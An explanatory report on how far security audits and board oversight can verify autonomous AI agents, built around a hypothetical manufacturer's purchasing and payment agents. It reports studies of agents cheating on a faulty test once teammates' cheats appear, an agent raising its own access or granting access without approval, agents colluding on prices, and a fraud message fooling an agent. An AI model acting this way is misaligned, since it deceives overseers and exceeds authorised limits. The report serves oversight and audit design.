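# Auditing autonomous AI systems: what security audits and board oversight can and cannot verify

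## What an audit is, and what makes AI agents hard to audit

In an audit, someone independent gathers evidence about a claim and reports whether the evidence supports it. Companies buy audits of their accounts, information security and legal compliance because lenders, customers and regulators cannot inspect these things themselves. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments. As companies give agents work that people or fixed software used to do, the same outsiders want the same kind of assurance about the agents. Agents are hard to audit because they choose their own steps, so nobody can tell in advance from an agent's code what it will do. They also interact with other agents, and a group of agents can behave in ways that no single member does.

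A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial pumps leaves its buying to an AI purchasing agent, which monitors stock levels, requests quotes from three suppliers and places the orders. Each supplier uses its own AI sales agent to provide the quotes. When an invoice arrives, the purchasing agent sends it to a payment agent, which pays it from the manufacturer's bank account. Under the manufacturer's rules, the purchasing agent cannot access the bank account, the payment agent may pay only invoices that match an order, and a manager must approve any order above €50,000.

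### The parts of an audit

Audits are the most familiar form of assurance, which means a justified conclusion, by someone other than the responsible party, that a claim meets stated criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for assurance, and the framework in its *2021 Handbook Volume 3* involves at least three parties. The responsible party, here the manufacturer, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner examines it independently. The intended users rely on the result, and they must include somebody besides the responsible party, such as a bank that lends to the manufacturer. Users can also be inside the same company, such as a supervisory board that wants assurance about information from the executives.

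The examiner then needs a claim, criteria to judge it by, and enough evidence to form an opinion, which concludes a written report. For example, the manufacturer might claim that no order above €50,000 went out between January and June without a manager's approval. The criterion would come from the purchasing policy, and the evidence would include the orders, the approvals and perhaps the suppliers' own copies of the orders.

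The IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria lead different examiners to reasonably consistent results when they apply them to similar cases. Vague expectations do not qualify, however much evidence an examiner collects. For example, "A manager approves every order above €50,000" is a usable criterion, but "The agents behave responsibly" is too vague.

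The IAASB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the examiner obtains it directly, and when it is written. Evidence that a company generates internally is more reliable if the controls around it work. A log from the purchasing agent's own server is therefore only as reliable as the protection on that server, and a supplier's copy of the same order would usually be stronger evidence.

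Examiners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the company complied. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the company did not comply. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because examiners test only selected items, internal controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

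Under the IAASB's rules, a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance, the weaker form. An examiner who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, and may not give a clean opinion of either kind if the company withholds evidence that the work requires. A company that cannot say what its agents should have done, or cannot show what they did, therefore gains nothing by asking for limited assurance instead.

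People who work on AI use "audit" more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for examining the laboratories that build the most capable models, separates two activities that are often called audits. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation, as a benchmark does. An audit may include both. A benchmark score provides assurance only when someone independent compares it with a claim and a criterion.

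### Whether a rule is sound and whether it worked

A control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as the manager's approval or the block between the purchasing agent and the bank account. Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. *AS 2201* defines both terms. It is the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of listed companies in the United States. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect the failure if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control runs as designed and the person who performs it has that authority and competence.

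If the purchasing agent can split an €80,000 order into two of €40,000 to avoid the manufacturer's approval step, the step has a design flaw, even if managers carefully approve every large order. If the software adds up related orders, but an engineer switched it off for a week in March, the design is sound but the operation failed.

Auditors can test whether a control works by questioning staff, watching the work, inspecting documents or carrying out the control again themselves. The PCAOB lists these methods from weakest to strongest. Questioning alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can count as effective without having run perfectly every time.

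Reports on companies that process data or transactions for others distinguish the design of controls from their operation. Under the international standard for these reports, in the IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 2*, a type 1 report covers the design of the controls and gives no opinion on whether they operated. A type 2 report also covers their operation throughout a stated period, and must include a warning about the risk of projecting its findings onto later periods. The examiner cannot use good results from earlier years to justify less testing this year.

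AI agents are hard to fit into this scheme when they perform the control themselves. The PCAOB generally treats an automated control as lower-risk than one that depends on a person, provided the surrounding computer controls work. It also treats the significance of the judgement a control requires as a factor in its risk. A payment agent that decides whether an invoice matches an order is automated but also exercises judgement, and the standard's criterion of "competence" was written for people.

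### What an agent is, and how agents affect one another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose model plus tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are called scaffolding. Users often state a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans how to reach it with much less human help than earlier systems needed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) quotes a European Union definition that likewise focuses on agents' ability to fulfil "goals rather than isolated tasks" without step-by-step instructions.

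The model is only one part of an agent, which matters to an auditor because the same model with access to a bank account becomes a different agent that can fail in different ways. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by examining one component as if it were the whole. They add that changes to the model, the software around it or users' habits can make a sound finding misleading within days or weeks.

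A multi-agent system is several agents that affect one another, whether one company runs them or many. The pump manufacturer's arrangement contains five, and they affect one another by several routes:

- Delegation: the purchasing agent hands the payment agent a task.
- Messages: the purchasing agent and the sales agents negotiate in text.
- Shared files: both of the manufacturer's agents read and update one ledger of orders, so each acts on what the other left there.
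- Markets: the sales agents may react to one another's prices without exchanging a word.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, uses the biologists' term "stigmergy" for coordination among AI agents through traces left in a shared environment. An auditor who collects only messages would miss this coordination.

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that does not appear when each agent is examined alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes teams in which someone has assigned every agent a role from open settings in which structure develops from local interactions. The manufacturer assigned roles to its own two agents, but nobody assigned roles to the five. In one experiment cited in *The CASE Framework*, groups of 24 to 200 agents playing repeated coordination games developed shared conventions, along with collective biases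 that no individual agent had.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code and fail it, or report the fault. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated by writing the forbidden code. Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that listed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, were the same throughout.

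The effect depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect can also occur without a teammate's work in view. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty file and were not told this. So an examiner who knew what the agents were going to read could provoke much of the behaviour by testing one agent. But the agents write the shared file as they work, so its contents do not exist yet when the examiner runs the test. Vaid used only coding problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unknown how often a first cheat arises in a working company. Still, a ledger has the same structure as the shared file if it shows the payment agent that someone paid an unmatched invoice and that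 the system marked it settled.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose the manufacturer pays an invoice for goods it never ordered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that people tend to confuse in such cases. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can tell whether the agents broke a rule and, if they did, who or what was responsible. This requires auditability, which means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct its conduct, check it and attribute it. Auditing is the work of doing so. A company whose system lacks auditability can commission many audits and still not achieve accountability.

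A system's audit trail is the preserved record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for a record that can support a defensible verdict. One concerns the responsibility chain, which runs from the person who gave an instruction through each agent and tool to the resulting action. In their example, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which picks an outside add-on, which calls an outside service. The log shows the last call and who made it, but not who started the task or that the second agent chose the add-on on the spot.

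Nirupam Samanta, writing for ISACA, the professional association of information-systems auditors, describes hypothetical cases that an auditor might face. In one, an agent told to speed up a system raises its own access rights for 30 minutes. The auditor looks for a ticket or a manager's approval and finds only a single log line: "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." In another, an agent creates hundreds of short-lived software identities, which vanish before the tools that review access can register them. In both cases, the evidence that auditors normally rely on was never created, even though the agent did not act maliciously and may not have made a mistake.

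Agents are also harder to audit because the available evidence depends on when the audit takes place. Nian and colleagues point out that before deployment, an examiner can read code and settings but has no conduct to examine. While the agents run, software can intercept and record each action. Afterwards, an examiner has only whatever evidence survived and cannot add details that nobody captured.

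According to Nian and colleagues, a dashboard for monitoring agents can show every prompt and tool name yet omit approvals and the caller's identity, and lack any protection against later editing. Better-behaved models do not solve this problem, because poor records hinder an auditor just as much when the model behaves well. Nian and colleagues also believe that most deployed agent systems lack the records needed to answer basic questions about what they did. That may well be right, but their survey covered only six open-source projects and used security flaws as a proxy, so it is weak evidence about the records companies keep privately.

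### Three questions about the purchasing agents

A bank that lends to the manufacturer might ask:

- Were the access rules in force?
- What did the agents do last Tuesday?
- Will the agents jointly do harm next month?

The question about access rules concerns controls, and it is the one existing audit practice is best suited to answer. The written rules serve as criteria. An examiner can inspect the settings and their change history, try a payment that the system should block, and give reasonable assurance about a stated period. But confirming that every rule was in force leaves much of the agent's conduct unverified. The purchasing agent could still have split the €80,000 order in two.

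The question about last Tuesday concerns past conduct. The facts are settled, but an examiner may not be able to recover them. To find out why the order went out in two halves, the examiner would need the agent's inputs, including whatever the sales agents wrote to it, and the suppliers hold their side of that exchange. Even a full reconstruction of Tuesday would not establish what happened on Wednesday, when someone may have switched off the approval step.

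The standards are least helpful for claims about future behaviour, such as what the agents will do next month. The IAASB allows assurance on forward-looking information such as financial forecasts, and expects less objective evidence for it. It is stricter about processes. Conclusions ordinarily cover only the period under examination, and the examiner gives none on whether the process will keep working. An examiner could check a claim that the manufacturer tested the agents together under stated conditions and recorded stated losses. How far those results apply to next month depends on how closely next month resembles the tests, and a supplier can replace the model behind its sales agent at any time.

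"Harm" also needs a definition before auditors can use it as a criterion. Paying twice for the same bearings is easy to judge, but it is much harder to judge a case where three sales agents drift towards the same high price without any agreement between their owners. The sales agents belong to the suppliers, so the manufacturer cannot test all five agents together unless the suppliers agree.

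## What a security audit checks

Companies that sell business software often answer questions about their access rules with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In this report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the controls at a company that handles data for its customers. Accountants have produced SOC reports since 2011, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is an examination, not a certification, and provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

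### A SOC 2 engagement from scope to opinion

OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* is a typical Type 2 report, which covers the operation of controls as well as their design. OneTrust sells software that helps companies collect evidence for security audits, and the audit firm Schellman examined that software for the year to 30 April 2026.

The audit covered only one of OneTrust's products. The company also chose which of the five categories in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) to include. It chose security, availability and confidentiality, but not privacy or processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation.

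OneTrust's managers then described the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data, and listed its controls. For example, a manager must approve access before anyone grants it, managers review access every quarter, and every change to the live system needs approval in a ticketing system. The managers formally asserted that the description was accurate and that the controls were well designed and had worked. Schellman had to check all of this, but the company supplied the first account of what the system contains.

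Schellman tested the controls by questioning staff, watching processes and inspecting records. Its listed methods do not include carrying out a control again, the test the PCAOB ranks as strongest. For a control that runs repeatedly, the auditor gets a list of every time it ran, preferably straight from the system, and picks a sample. Schellman uses professional judgement to set the sample size, based on how many failures it could tolerate and how many it expects. It does not always report that size. For example, to check that a security committee met every quarter, it read the minutes "for a sample of quarters", without saying how many.

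The report lists each test beside its control. Any result other than "No exceptions noted" may mean that the control failed, changed, or never had occasion to run. For instance, OneTrust requires background checks on new employees, but the product's team hired nobody that year, so Schellman could not test whether the checks took place. An emergency stop for an AI agent could likewise go untested if nobody needed it during the period. An exception does not necessarily lead to a bad opinion, because other controls may make up for the failure.

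Schellman signed its opinion on 26 May 2026. It concluded that, in all material respects, the description was accurate, the design was suitable and the controls had operated effectively throughout the year.

### How much a clean sample proves

An auditor who finds no failures in a sample has not shown that the control never failed. Suppose a control fails in a fraction p of all cases, and the auditor draws n cases independently and at random. The chance of drawing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

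(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this limit, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no failures. The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean samples | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Approximation (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1% |

Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent placed 1,000 orders above €50,000 in a year. If an auditor checks 25 of them and finds a manager's approval for each, about 110 orders could still lack approval. Checking 60 with the same result lowers that number to a little under 50.

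The formula assumes random selection. Schellman sometimes selects items by judgement, which may be sensible but means the formula no longer applies exactly. The list also has to be complete. If the purchasing agent splits an €80,000 order in two, neither half appears on the list of orders above €50,000, so no sample from that list can reveal the problem. The formula also bounds only how often a control fails, not how much a failure costs, and a single unapproved order could be for €5 million.

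An auditor would need to sample the payment agent's decisions much as they would a clerk's. Auditors often test an automated control only once, reasoning that unchanged software treats every case alike. That reasoning is weak for the payment agent because a language model may judge two similar invoices differently, and a supplier might word an invoice to influence it.

### Suppliers outside the scope

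Most software companies depend on suppliers, such as a cloud host or the provider of an AI model. A company can include a supplier's controls in its SOC 2 audit or carve the supplier out, in which case the report names the supplier but the auditor does not examine it. OneTrust carved out Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its product and databases. The report lists three sets of controls that OneTrust expects AWS to have, including limits on physical access to servers. The auditor, Schellman, did not test them, and its opinion on OneTrust's controls depends on AWS having applied them. OneTrust reviews AWS's audit reports at least once a year, and a customer who wants assurance about the whole service would need to read them too.

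An audit report may not list a model provider even as a carved-out supplier. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform where METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from autonomous AI, tests models. It covers only the design of the controls, as of 1 August 2025. The platform connects to major AI providers, but AWS is the only supplier that the report carves out. OpenAI appears in a list of software, with its purpose given as "AI tool". This may be reasonable for METR, since the report concerns the security of its own platform. The omission would matter more for a company that sells an agent, because the provider could replace the model while every control at the audited company stayed the same.

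### Certificates and penetration tests

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks whether a company has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Customers usually see the certificate and its scope but not the individual tests, which a SOC 2 Type 2 report includes.

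ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to managing AI. It includes 38 controls, according to the website State of AI. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for assessing and overseeing its AI systems, but it does not verify what a particular agent did.

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system within agreed limits and report the weaknesses they find. OneTrust hires an outside firm to do this every year. The testers may find a flaw that nobody had thought to control for. But they try only some routes of attack, over a short time, and they give no opinion on whether the controls worked during the rest of the year.

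### The purchasing agents under audit

Suppose a software vendor hosts the pump manufacturer's purchasing and payment agents and provides a SOC 2 Type 2 report on them. Much of the audit works as it would for ordinary software, with some complications:

| Area | What the auditor can check | What agents complicate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent has its own account and a named owner | Agents may create accounts that disappear before anyone lists them |
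| Access | The purchasing agent cannot reach the bank account | One agent may grant access to another |
| Change management | Someone approved each change to the instructions, tools and model | The model provider may change the model |
| Log retention | The vendor kept the logs for the promised time and limited who could delete them | A complete log of actions may not explain them |

In another of the hypothetical cases that Samanta describes for ISACA, an agent that manages a knowledge system gives a new AI assistant read access without formal approval. When asked why, the agent replies that the assistant needed the access to meet the user's objective. A conventional audit can handle this case if the auditor finds it. If the rule requires a manager's approval and there is none, the auditor records an exception, however sensible the agent's reason. But if the auditor's list of access changes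 covers only those that people requested, the agent's decision will not be on it.

Existing change management rules also apply to agents. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* highlights the separation of duties in the 2022 guidance on change management. Whoever writes a change should not also approve it. An agent that edits its own instructions and deploys them would break that rule, just as an engineer would by approving their own change.

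The audit is much less able to detect a harmful act that is within an agent's permissions. Suppose a supplier's sales agent tells the purchasing agent that bearings will soon run short. The purchasing agent then orders €45,000 worth every week until the manufacturer has ten years' supply. It uses its own credentials, and each order is below the €50,000 limit. The payment agent pays only invoices that match an order, and the logs are complete. Every control in the table has worked, so the auditor has no exception to report.

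State of AI quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as advising in April 2026 that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output. The claim about output is a little too strong, because an auditor can check output against a definite rule. For example, the vendor could include processing integrity in the audit's scope and block any order that exceeds three months' forecast demand. The auditor could then test the block, which would have stopped the bearings order if operated properly. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and an agent with a broad goal can do harm in many ways that no rule covers.

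### Guidance on agents

The AICPA issued its criteria in 2017 and last revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, before companies made wide use of AI agents. KPMG says in a notice for its webcast *The future of SOC reporting* that forthcoming changes should update the criteria for technologies such as AI. It also asks auditors to consider whether a company's use of AI affects the system description, the risk assessment and the skills the audit team needs. For now, the audit firm Baker Tilly advises companies to address AI risks within the existing SOC 2 framework.

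Samanta's advice for ISACA is more specific to agents. Samanta recommends that companies register each agent as they would a human user, log who or what started every action and why, and keep the agent's logic under version control so that an auditor can see which version was running. Companies should also limit what an agent can access or create, set an alert for when it crosses a boundary, and log the options it rejected. An auditor could turn most of these proposals into testable controls, but they are one practitioner's recommendations, not a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard, but it covers AI management in general and sets no detailed tests for agents.

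In 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, asked for information on agent security. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats that the researchers considered specific to multi-agent systems. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative's framework had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, the possibility that an agent will act differently when given the same task twice. They averaged 1.231 on a three-point scale in this area, below the 2 that the researchers considered the minimum. The scores are rough because the researchers used generative AI to draw up the first list of about 1,700 threats, and a single certified specialist carried out the initial review.

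One of the threats affects the manufacturer's approval step. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that reduce a complex operation to a harmless phrase, such as "Update customer record". In a multi-agent system, the screen may show what one agent intends but not the payments that another agent will make as a result. An auditor can confirm from the log that the manager clicked the approval button, but not that the manager understood what would happen next.

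### Anthropic's missing filters

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 is a useful test of control audits. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations with its models, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

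The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later used one of its models to search them. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

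An ordinary SOC 2 audit would probably have missed the gap. Its criteria concern the protection of systems and data, so Anthropic would have needed to add a claim about the classifiers for the audit to cover them. Even then, the auditor would have started from the company's own description of where the classifiers run. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it might well have left those platforms out of a description written for an auditor that winter. Sampling the classifiers' logs would not have helped, because the affected conversations left no entries in them.

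Yet an auditor could have found the gap with fairly simple tests. Comparing the number of exchanges in the raw transcripts with the number the classifiers screened would have revealed a difference of millions. The auditor could also have logged in as a contractor and sent a request that the classifiers should block. One request would have been enough, because the classifiers screened no contractor traffic. Requests through the ordinary customer service would never have exposed the problem, because the setting did not affect that route. An auditor could also have asked for a list of every setting that can disable a safeguard and the accounts that use each one.

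These tests depend on someone looking beyond the systems the company has listed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other such problems it did not know about.

### Reports without adequate testing

A SOC 2 report is worth little if nobody carried out the tests. In early 2026, an anonymous former customer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, of producing fake reports, and published what they said were leaked reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the main claims. DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions were written before the audit period ended, and that reports rated controls as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing.

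Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes its pre-written board minutes and policies as templates for customers to adapt, and argues that reports naturally look alike when companies follow the same standards. The founders also called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Infinity Compliance reports that one founder later apologised for operational gaps and offered every customer a free repeat audit. These responses don't establish whether the auditors did their work. The accuser is anonymous, and neither similar wording nor an offer of new audits proves fraud.

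The AICPA has described the same kind of problem without naming Delve. In the Journal of Accountancy podcast, Pawlicki said some software vendors allegedly promise clean opinions and draft standard reports, which an accountant then signs without performing an examination. In the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, the AICPA also warned accountants about contracts that let a vendor set the deadline or the fee. Pawlicki and others at the AICPA believe most SOC work is sound, but they have given no figures for how much is not.

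The AICPA has since changed how accountants check one another's SOC 2 work. In May 2026, it told peer reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients suggest that the firm did not adapt its work to each system, which would violate professional standards.

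A customer with only one report cannot make that comparison, but can still ask about the testing. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, suggests checking whether the tests suit the controls and whether the controls reflect the business's risks. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* also warns that rushed auditors may rely too heavily on what the client tells them. The pump manufacturer could ask its vendor how many agent decisions the auditor sampled, where the list of decisions came from, and how the auditor knew the list was complete.

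## Why approving each agent does not approve the system

An auditor can confirm that the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent and payment agent each have only the access the company approved, but the two may still be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proved that two agents can jointly do something forbidden that neither can do alone, if it requires a capability from each.

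### Two safe agents and an unsafe pair

Suppose the purchasing agent can update suppliers' bank details in the ledger but has no access to the manufacturer's bank account. The payment agent can release payments but cannot edit those details. Neither agent alone can send the manufacturer's money to a fraudster.

A fraudster posing as a bearings supplier then writes to the purchasing agent that the supplier has changed banks. The purchasing agent updates the ledger. The supplier's next invoice is genuine and matches an order for €30,000, so the payment agent pays it into the fraudster's account. Both agents have followed the manufacturer's rules. The purchasing agent never used the manufacturer's bank account, the invoice matched an order, and the order was too small to need a manager's approval.

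Spera's smallest example has three capabilities, which here would be:

- c: change a supplier's bank details
- r: release a payment
- f: send money to an account the supplier does not own, which is forbidden

The one rule connecting them is that c and r together make f possible. Spera defines the closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), as everything reachable from A. Computing it means applying every rule whose conditions A meets, adding the results to A, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

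| Agents examined | Capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | {c} | {c} | Yes |
| Payment agent | {r} | {r} | Yes |
| Both together | {c, r} | {c, r, f} | No |

The table is a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that safe sets always combine into a safe set. The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B). Every capability the pair could reach would then be one that at least one agent could reach alone, and approving the agents separately would be enough.

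For larger groups, Spera looks for minimal unsafe sets, such as {c, r}, which become safe if any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain such a set. An auditor can quickly check whether a given set is minimal by computing its closure, then recomputing it with each capability removed in turn. Spera states that this check is computationally hard (coNP-complete), which appears to be a mistake. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard, because their number may grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

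The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that some agents that are safe alone are unsafe as a pair, not that most are. It covers what agents could do without estimating how likely they are to do it. The purchasing agent, for example, might well ignore the fraudster. Someone also has to write down the forbidden outcomes and the rules beforehand, and omitting a rule can make an unsafe pair look safe.

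Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of privileges for decades. Spera applies the idea to AI agents and their tools. In 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. The records came from ordinary tasks, not accidents, so the figure shows only that such steps are common.

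The manufacturer could stop this fraud by redesigning the payment agent to hold any payment to a changed account until a person has phoned the supplier, so Spera goes too far in writing that better component design cannot fix the problem. But nobody would see the need for that rule by examining the payment agent alone.

### Segregation of duties

Accountants could reply that they already look for dangerous combinations. Under segregation of duties, a company divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. The US Government Accountability Office covers the practice under control activities in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations to extend the practice to AI agents instead of inventing a replacement.

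Developers can also build it into the software that runs the agents. In *L3M* (2026), a design for such software, an agent can grant access rights to agents it creates but never to itself. In one optional arrangement, a builder agent writes a program but cannot run it, and a runner agent runs the program but cannot change it.

The manufacturer has already segregated these duties, as an accountant would ask. One agent changes bank details and another releases payments. An auditor who searches for a single account with both rights will find none, even though this combination is the unsafe pair in Spera's model.

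With human clerks, the split works because the second clerk can notice something the first one missed, such as a change in the supplier's bank, or refuse to join a fraud for fear of dismissal. A payment agent instructed only to match invoices with orders provides neither check.

Segregation therefore protects the manufacturer only if whoever releases the payment checks the bank details against information that the purchasing agent did not supply. The payment agent could compare the account number with the one in the supplier's signed contract and withhold payment if they differ. In Spera's terms, the closure of {c, r} would then no longer contain f, because the fraud would also require the capability to alter the contract, which neither agent has.

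The two agents also need to fail independently. If they run on the same model, a message that fools one may fool the other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers, but a company that buys both agents from one vendor may not get it.

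Agents that are supposed to act independently may also coordinate. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board when they had no direct channel.

Dividing duties has a further drawback, because it also divides information. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the bank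 fraud, the purchasing agent sees the suspicious message and the payment agent sees the payment, but neither sees both.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can instead design the agents so that safety does carry over from the parts to the whole. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract that guarantees something about its behaviour if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Engineers write this as ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, meaning that component C guarantees G under assumption A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that another service provides valid information about that limit.

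The manufacturer could write these contracts:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Only a manager can issue a confirmation code | It changes bank details only with a valid code |
| Payment agent | A manager has confirmed every account number in the ledger | It pays only matched invoices, into the account in the ledger |

The purchasing agent's guarantee supports the payment agent's assumption if a manager confirmed the original entries and nobody else can edit them. Together, the contracts then ensure that money goes only to confirmed accounts. An auditor could reach a conclusion about the pair by checking each agent against its own contract and checking that the contracts fit together.

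*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, for this to work, the agents' separate obligations must jointly imply the safety goal for the whole system. The method also allows circular contracts, in which each agent assumes that all the others meet their obligations. This is consistent with Spera's theorem that safety does not carry over automatically, because contracts add the missing restrictions on how the agents combine.

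A guarantee is only as strong as the mechanism that enforces it. Telling the purchasing agent to "change bank details only with a code" is weak, because a language model may not follow the instruction. Software that rejects any change without a valid code is much stronger. The interface should also be narrow, because a form with fields for an account number and a code leaves far less room for a misleading message than free text does.

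Broader expectations are harder to turn into rules that software can enforce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for a whole task. On one benchmark, language models kept the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating ordinary language into a formal planning language. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures could change a lot with more research. The review gave seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

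Contracts therefore work well for account numbers, payment limits and access rights. They help much less with negotiations between the purchasing agent and the suppliers' sales agents. The manufacturer can cap the price its agent may accept, but it cannot list every misleading thing a sales agent might write.

### Teams that check less than a single agent

Access rights and contracts limit what agents can do. Experiments show that agents can also make different choices when they work in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight modules, and eight coder agents wrote one each. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another.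 Within each comparison, every agent ran on the same model.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the researchers made these goals incompatible. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, while catching 27 of the 28 cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise. Their safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

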